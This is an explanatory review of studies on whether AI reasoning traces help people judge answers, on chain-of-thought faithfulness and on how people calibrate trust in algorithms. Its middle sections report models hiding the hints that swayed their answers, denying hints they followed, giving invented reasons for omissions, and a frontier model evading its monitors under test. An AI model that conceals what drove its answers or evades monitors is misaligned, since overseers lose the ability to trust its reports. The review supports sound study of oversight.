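The two formats differed in how readily people accepted answers. Traces made people more accepting than the answer alone did, while two-sided explanations left their readiness to accept, measured by c, about the same. The better format therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If it were right 30% of the time, those figures would be 55% and 57%. Even with the more accurate AI, two-sided explanations would be preferable if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times the harm of rejecting a right one.

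It isn't clear why arguments on both sides would help, since the model had to object to every answer, including the right ones. In the calculus example, where R1's answer is right, the objections list only mistakes someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution. Readers could have noticed the difference if the objections to wrong answers pointed to mistakes R1 had actually made, but the researchers did not examine this possibility.

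People found two-sided explanations helpful 72% of the time, compared with 83% for one-sided explanations and only 57% for full traces. The question was whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They therefore gave the highest rating to a defence that another model had written afterwards, and the lowest to the text that R1 wrote on the way to its answer. (Whether such a trace is faithful to what determined the answer is a separate question.)

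### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Chen and colleagues studied people who had good reason to overrule the AI. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and earned money for correct decisions. They learned from ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. The formula that determined who should be hired weighted personality fit more heavily than education or experience.

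For the first 20 candidates, people saw only the scores for education and experience, which were also the only information the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had. For the other 20, they also saw the personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, people decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, one saw one paragraph and one saw three paragraphs.

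| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when only the person knew the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing the personality score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People in all three groups agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from that information, even though they had already made their own decision and knew exactly what the AI was missing.

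The reduced gain somewhat overstates the harm. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of candidates, so it also shrinks if the reasoning improves decisions about the first set. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning did improve those decisions modestly, because the AI was better than people at using education and experience alone.

The researchers also had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning so that people could read it in a reasonable time. For the long version, they asked for three reasons that supported the decision, written as if the AI were still working it out. For the short version, they asked for a clear decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". These instructions removed much of the doubt that might have made a trace more useful than a justification. The result may apply to products that show polished summaries, but it provides little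 evidence about full traces.

Doubts in the text might not have helped much anyway. In the paper's example, the AI recommends against a candidate because the company had rejected someone with the same experience and better education. That argument is sensible given the information the AI had, but it is weak because the personality score was missing, and checking the written steps would not reveal that.

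### Summaries and full traces

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT questions and an AI chatbot that answered five of the questions correctly. People had to consult the chatbot at least once per question and could then ask it anything else. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

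| | Answer only | Summary with answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not improve people's answers. Both groups used the same model, GPT-5, so the comparison is fairly clean. But people with summaries also had to rate the reasoning after every question, which may have affected their opinion of the AI.

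The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret, because the experiment can't show that reading the trace caused it. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full trace, so the researchers used another model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but they may not have been equally helpful when people asked for more. The button could also have affected the score. The researchers added it to encourage people to form their own view before seeing the answer, much like cognitive forcing, and some people may have decided without looking at it.

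Neither summaries nor full traces helped people judge their own work. All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right, so the group with full traces overestimated its score the most. Steyvers and colleagues used a measure of how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, on which guesswork scores 0.5. On that measure, people scored 0.59 with answers only, 0.59 with summaries and 0.56 with full traces.

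### Noticing a flaw

Showing an AI's reasoning can expose its mistakes only if readers notice them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in reasoning about moral judgements. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted a flaw in some of the reasoning, and they asked everyone whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

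| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Contains invented details | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who noticed a flaw trusted the AI much less (1.99 on average) than those who missed it (3.12), who trusted it almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Readers find a missing step much harder to notice than a false or contradictory one. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases, though some of these steps may have been too obvious to need stating. But the researchers asked people directly about errors, and ordinary users, whom nobody asks, probably notice fewer.

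The format of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats using arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked for errors that the researchers had planted in some of the texts and chose a favourite format. The table covers four of the six formats.

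| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the planted error | Reported an error in sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

In total, 62% of people preferred one of the three structured formats, but people found errors most reliably in plain text. The popularity of any single format means little, since 26% and 22% are 13 and 11 people. The false report rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are also only about two and five people out of 26. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is harder to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect which errors the researchers planted. In the factual problems, for example, they planted errors only in the series of smaller questions and the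 template.

Finding a flaw in the reasoning is also different from finding a wrong answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check simple factual claims with an AI's help. Each of the AI's answers came with either correct or flawed reasoning. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning first places Miami in California and then places it on the Atlantic.

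In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. One participant wrote that if they saw something wrong in a step, "I won't trust the answer". But rejecting the answer about Miami would be a mistake. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose correlation between the correctness of a reasoning trace and the correctness of its answer, so a flawed step may be weak evidence against an answer. Because Sun and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were right, their experiment can't show whether reading the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

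The experiment also varied when the reasoning appeared: with the answer, after a short delay or when people pressed a button. The timing had no significant effect on trust or acceptance, but each version had only 22 or 23 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Certainty phrases

Sun and colleagues ended some of the AI's reasoning with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question". People accepted 96% of answers when the AI sounded certain, 91% when it gave no indication and 84% when it sounded unsure. These sentences appeared equally often with correct and flawed reasoning, so they didn't indicate whether the reasoning was correct. Yet they changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than the 8-point difference between correct and flawed reasoning.

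Park and colleagues got a different result when they varied the wording throughout the reasoning, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". Confident wording barely changed people's trust or their agreement with the verdict. But only 40.5% of people reported an error when the wording was confident, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when hedged.

The design of the experiments may explain the difference in trust. Sun and colleagues showed each participant certain, uncertain and neutral versions within a few minutes, which would have made the contrast obvious, whereas Park and colleagues showed each participant only one text. Their participants were also judging moral questions, on which people tend to have their own opinions, and their trust closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict.

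It is also unclear whether confident wording made people worse at spotting flaws. The three percentages average about 46%, but people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed texts, so the three percentages appear to include texts with sound reasoning too. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report an error in any text.

Doubts in a real trace raise a similar problem. They may reassure readers as easily as warn them, since some of Sun and colleagues' participants said they valued reasoning in which the AI corrected itself. In the calculus example, R1's trace contains several doubts about its method, but its answer is right. None of these experiments measured whether doubts are more common or more serious in traces that lead to wrong answers.

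### Why the results differ

Full traces seemed to help people judge answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, but people with full traces did worse in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differed. Palod and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject an answer to a problem that most of them could not solve. Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer themselves, and could do this fairly well, since even the group with full traces outscored the AI.

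Readers' existing knowledge may therefore matter a great deal, and one of Palod and colleagues' results fits this explanation. A trace was associated with a rise in correct judgements from 47% to 59% among people who said they could not solve a problem, but a fall from 80% to 64% among those who said they knew the answer immediately. A trace may give useful clues to people with nothing else to go on, but distract people who would do better to rely on their own knowledge. Chen and colleagues' hiring managers were among the latter once they knew the personality scores. This explanation is tentative, though, because few people said they knew an answer immediately, and those people did about as well with a summary (79%) as without any reasoning.

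Length alone does not explain the differences. People did better with summaries than with full traces in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, but slightly worse with summaries in Palod and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues found no difference in agreement between one paragraph and three. A longer text is worth the effort if it contains steps that the reader has the ability and time to check. Palod and colleagues expected people to spend about 20 minutes on eight hard problems and the questionnaires. Few could have worked through every calculation in that time, so most people who saw a trace probably judged it by their general impression.

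These results depend on the AI's accuracy, as the results for interfaces A and B did. Palod and colleagues deliberately used an AI that was right half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with a trace and 59% without one. About half of that 13-point improvement would come from people being more willing to accept any answer when they see a trace.

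Whether seeing an AI's reasoning improves people's decisions depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was more accurate than people when neither had the personality scores, and less accurate when only the people had them. Showing its reasoning made people agree with it more in both cases. This slightly improved their decisions when the AI was more accurate, but kept them from making full use of what they knew when it was less accurate.

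## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the answer

How much it matters whether a reasoning trace is faithful depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Valid, faithful and checkable reasoning

Suppose someone asks a model whether 2,021 is prime, and the prompt contains an answer key that gives 2,021 as 43 × 47. The model takes the factors from the key and answers that 2,021 is not prime, but its trace describes trying one possible factor after another until 43 works.

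The reasoning is valid, because a number with the factors 43 and 47 cannot be prime, and anyone can check it by multiplying them. But it is not faithful, because the search it describes did not determine the answer.

The trace's unfaithfulness doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about 2,021, because the proof is valid whatever its origin. It does matter to someone who plans to give the model a thousand other numbers without a key, because predicting what the model will do next requires a faithful trace. This trace suggests that the model can factor numbers of this size, when it only copied the answer. Only a faithful trace would have shown them that the model might repeat a misprint in a later key.

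A trace can also have some of these properties without the others. One that accurately reports a botched calculation is faithful but not valid. The summary in Palod and colleagues' calculus example could be both valid and faithful, but a reader could not check it because it only mentioned "the necessary calculations". Researchers sometimes blur these distinctions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts reasoning with gaps or contradictions as unfaithful, although such a trace may accurately record a muddled process.

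Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful. No single test detects all three. In the first, the model has already settled on its answer and is writing a justification for it. In the second, writing the text lets the model do more computation, but the words describe something else. In the third, the wording encodes information that an ordinary reader would miss.

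### The hint test

The most common test plants an influence and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

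Only the hint in the question is different, so it probably caused the answer to change. Stated reasoning that doesn't mention the hint leaves out something that determined the answer.

Miles Turpin and others introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models followed misleading features of a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models writing "I don't see any hints in this question" while following one.

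*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the traces in 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its score. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

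DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime and that the two judges applied different criteria. Neither figure is therefore a general measure of how faithful DeepSeek-R1 is.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Changing only the criteria for whether a model acknowledged a hint can change the results a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4%. A combined method, which passed the cases without such phrases to a panel of three language models, found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. The results differed far more for some hints than for others.

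| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, combined method | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods can disagree. In an invented example, a trace begins "The professor favours C, but let me work it out", and the rest is an argument for C that doesn't mention the professor again. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the argument depends on the professor's opinion would not count it.

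The choice of method also affects which models look best. The combined method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked them seventh and third. *Lie to Me* nevertheless describes the ranking as stable. Young did not have people label the traces, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is more accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may sometimes lead a model to an argument that then determines the answer. A trace that gave the argument but left out the hint would be incomplete, but what it contained would be true.

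### What the visible answer leaves out

Models mention hints much less often in their answers than in their reasoning traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a keyword search on 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted answer.

| Where the search found the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

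OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case. Keywords appeared in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may be due to the length of the traces. They typically run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), which makes them more likely to contain ordinary keywords such as "source", "pattern" or "evaluation". Yet the gap is not inevitable, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer in only 24% and 20% of cases. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

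### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Few real prompts contain leaked answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ordinary factual questions in reversed pairs, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash applied different standards to two versions of a question about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no, and its stated reason was that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126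 times. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that the stated standard did not determine the answer.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of questions, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far better on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

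That last figure, 0.04%, is compatible with Anthropic's 25% because it is a share of all pairs, and in most of them the model may have had no bias to report. Anthropic counted only the traces where a hint had changed the answer, and 25% of those mentioned the hint.

Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation, that word order affects which facts a model recalls. Its traces might then be faithful reports of inconsistent memory. But they found signs of the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation.

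### Whether the trace affects the answer

If a model's stated reasoning produces its answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on an early Anthropic model by cutting its reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it and replacing it with dots. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording hardly reduced it, so the team found no sign that the model was doing useful hidden computation or relying on coded wording.

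Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their stated reasoning in most tasks, and concluded that this reasoning was less faithful. The title of a later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), suggests a simpler explanation. A model that can answer a question without reasoning will give the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, so the test may partly measure how easy the question is for that model.

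Recent experiments insert text into the traces of reasoning models. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then added a sentence to the trace saying that the model should avoid that item, for either a hostile reason (the model hates humans) or a mild one (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

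| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Hostile reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Mild reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The trace clearly affected the answer, although a direct order to omit something is stronger than most sentences in an ordinary trace. When asked to explain the omission, the models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

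The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. They seem to be calculated over all responses with an inserted reason, including those where the model listed the item anyway and had nothing to disclose. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the mild reason in up to 63% of the cases where it omitted the item. The same correction raises its rate for the hostile reason only to about 7%. Asking a model why it gave an answer therefore produces a new explanation, which may conflict with a trace that did affect the answer.

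How much the stated reasoning affects the answer also depends on how hard the task is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a mistake into one step of Google's Gemma-2-9B's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, then made it continue from there. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The model's ordinary accuracy on these three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

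The type of mistake does not explain the trend. The arithmetic mistakes were changed numbers or operations and the others were false statements, but when Jia and Mu used numerical mistakes on hard multistep arithmetic too, 64.5% led to wrong answers. But a model may follow a mistake on a hard problem partly because it cannot recognize the mistake, so a high rate does not show that the original trace fully described how the model reached its answer.

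### Answers settled early

Some models can give their final answer long before their reasoning trace reaches a conclusion. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its trace and made it answer immediately. On average across four kinds of task, the answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% average is lowered by one task, choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, it changed about half the time.

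In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied larger models. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared its predictions with those of another language model that read only the trace. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer well almost from the start, long before the trace revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both predictors improved at about the same rate, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar but smaller difference between easy and hard questions.

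Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a model has decided on its answer can still be faithful, just as a person who sees an answer immediately may still give their true reasons for it. But a trace that reads as open deliberation is misleading if the answer is already fixed.

The doubts in a trace may be more informative. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. These moments therefore seem to indicate that the model was uncertain about the question, though they did not consistently coincide with the shifts.

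### Informative without being fully faithful

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, argues that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard for most purposes. It compares a model's reasoning trace to a scratchpad. The model doesn't need to write down what it can work out at once, but if it cannot do a task without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear there.

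To test this, METR gave models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, with a clue to the answer. The problems had open numerical answers, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. METR considers lucky guesses a weakness of multiple-choice hint tests. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer, while others required the model to work it out. In one, an email said that the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta.

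METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that attributes the numbers to a dream but correctly works out 23 counts as faithful, even though the dream is invented. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed this test. Under the stricter rule that a trace must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

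METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each trace, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not, a d′ of about 4.2. It did almost as well when the clue simply gave the answer. Even at these rates, if only one run in 100 used a clue, only about one flag in five would be correct.

These results partly answer the pessimism about hint tests. A trace can omit its most embarrassing step and still contain enough to show what happened. Davies and Bearman also cite a study of 18 frontier models by Mayne and others, which found that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. But METR used a special prompt to make models rely on the clues, and its detector only had to tell whether a model had solved a hard problem or been given the answer. Ordinary readers, by contrast,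 want to notice influences they haven't been told to look for.

### Current frontier models

METR's argument applies most strongly to tasks that a model cannot do without a trace, and there are now fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as Davies and Bearman quote it, reports that the range of tasks Astra can complete without a trace has "greatly expanded". It also reports that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from the trace, and that Astra is better able to control what the trace contains.

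OpenAI adds in a safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where the researchers told it to do so. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits METR's account, since a model doing an easy task can write almost anything in its trace.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still finds its traces legible and informative. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so these results cannot show whose traces are most faithful. None of the three companies publishes a set of tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness.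 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on another.

### What a user can infer

Suppose a user includes their own guess in a question and wants to know whether it swayed the model. If the reasoning trace contains "the user thinks it is C, so I'll go with C", that is good evidence that the guess did. The trace is weaker evidence if it mentions the guess only in passing or not at all.

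Young examined only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint tests do not show how often traces mention hints that had no effect. Without that figure, readers cannot judge how well a mention indicates that a hint influenced the answer. If a hint sways 20% of answers and traces mention it in 70% of those cases, readers would still need to know how often traces mention it in the other 80% of answers.

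| How often traces mention a guess that had no effect | Chance of influence if the trace mentions it | Chance of influence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 7% |
| 50% | 26% | 13% |

If traces often mention harmless guesses, reading them tells the user little either way.

If the model could not solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a full trace probably contains the main steps, and the user can check it for a wrong assumption or a missing fact. If the question is easy for the model, the trace may have had little effect on the answer. Users often can't tell which kind of question they have asked, because what is hard for them may be easy for the model.

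A summary supports weaker conclusions than the full trace, because the summary may misrepresent the trace and the trace may misrepresent what determined the answer. If a trace mentions an influence 70% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the user sees it 35% of the time. The hint experiments used full traces, so they do not measure how much summaries keep. A user can read a summary as an outline of an argument for the answer and check any steps it includes, but the lack of any mention of an influence does not show that the influence was absent.

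The user can check this more directly by starting a new conversation and asking the question again without the guess, or with the comparison reversed, as researchers do. One repetition may differ by chance, but if the answer keeps changing with the guess, the guess is affecting it, whatever reasoning the trace contains.

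## How people learn from a system's successes and failures

Someone who can't tell from an answer or its reasoning whether to believe it can still go by how the system's earlier answers turned out. Learning this way takes four steps. The person starts with an expectation of how often the system is right, acts on an answer, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts the expectation. Psychologists often describe the adjustment with a simple rule:

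new expectation = old expectation + w × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight the person gives to the latest result. If w is 0.1, someone who expects a system to be right 80% of the time will expect 82% after a success and 72% after a failure. If they keep using the system and see every result, their expectation will end up near its actual accuracy.

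Learning from a system's successes and failures can go wrong at any step. People may stop using the system and so see no more results, or keep using it without finding out which answers were wrong. They may also give failures more weight than successes, or apply what they learned from one kind of question to another.

### After a visible mistake

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

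In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people hold mistakes against machines more than against humans. In their first study, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 forecasts themselves, and some did both, seeing the true result each time. The rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

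Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own were off by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The table gives their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
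| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to bet on it in three other studies. In two of these, people ranked US states by airline passengers, and their errors were about twice as large as the model's. In the other, people chose whether to bet on the model or on a stranger. The effect was still statistically significant in three of the four studies when Dietvorst and colleagues compared only people who had seen the model outperform a human with people who had not seen it perform.

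This reaction was partly reasonable, since people who expected an accurate model had good reason to think less of it after seeing it miss by 23 percentiles. But their pay depended on which forecaster was better, and their own larger misses did not clearly lower their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

They also had to choose one forecaster for every round. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore be reluctance to give up control.

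### Before any mistake

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was a pound off. Some people read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

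People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought other people had. The pattern was similar when they predicted song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to follow human advice more.

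Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can both be real because the experiments measured different stages of learning. Logg and colleagues did not tell people how well the algorithm had performed. They also repeated the part of the airline study in which nobody had seen any forecasts. Before making their own forecasts, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it or were about evenly split. People turned against it after seeing its mistakes.

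The two kinds of choice also differ in what people compare the algorithm with. The gap between 88% and 66% suggests that some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in one's own judgment. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people, who used the advice more.

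People can appreciate an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's estimate used the guesses of 314 other people. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have adopted this estimate outright, but they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way toward it.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People may also start with a published accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied whether such a figure still matters once people have seen the system at work. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on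 a large set of earlier cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

Halfway through the 40 cases, people saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The model's stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to its prediction before they saw these scores, and about 1.4% afterwards. People therefore still considered the stated accuracy after seeing the model's observed score, but gave it less weight.

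A third experiment, with 1,042 people, also varied the observed accuracy. People switched to the model's predictions more often after seeing it score higher, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. A further analysis of the first two experiments suggested that people compare the model's score with their own and trust it more if it did better, except when it scored far below its stated accuracy.

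This is more sensible than what Dietvorst and colleagues observed, and the form of the feedback may explain why. Yin and colleagues gave people two totals to compare. People in the 2015 studies saw one forecast at a time, and a numerical forecast is nearly always somewhat wrong, so even the better forecaster seemed to fail again and again. Few chatbot users ever see a score of either kind. (How much a score on 20 cases can establish is a separate question.)

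### Learning from conversations

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested learning with a language model that argues for its answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. That answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

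The table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Last conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students did learn, but the gap between the best and worst models was already 24 points in the first conversation, before either had a track record. In that conversation, the better model was arguing for a right answer and the worse one for a wrong answer. Chance may also have contributed, since these early figures come from about 20 students each.

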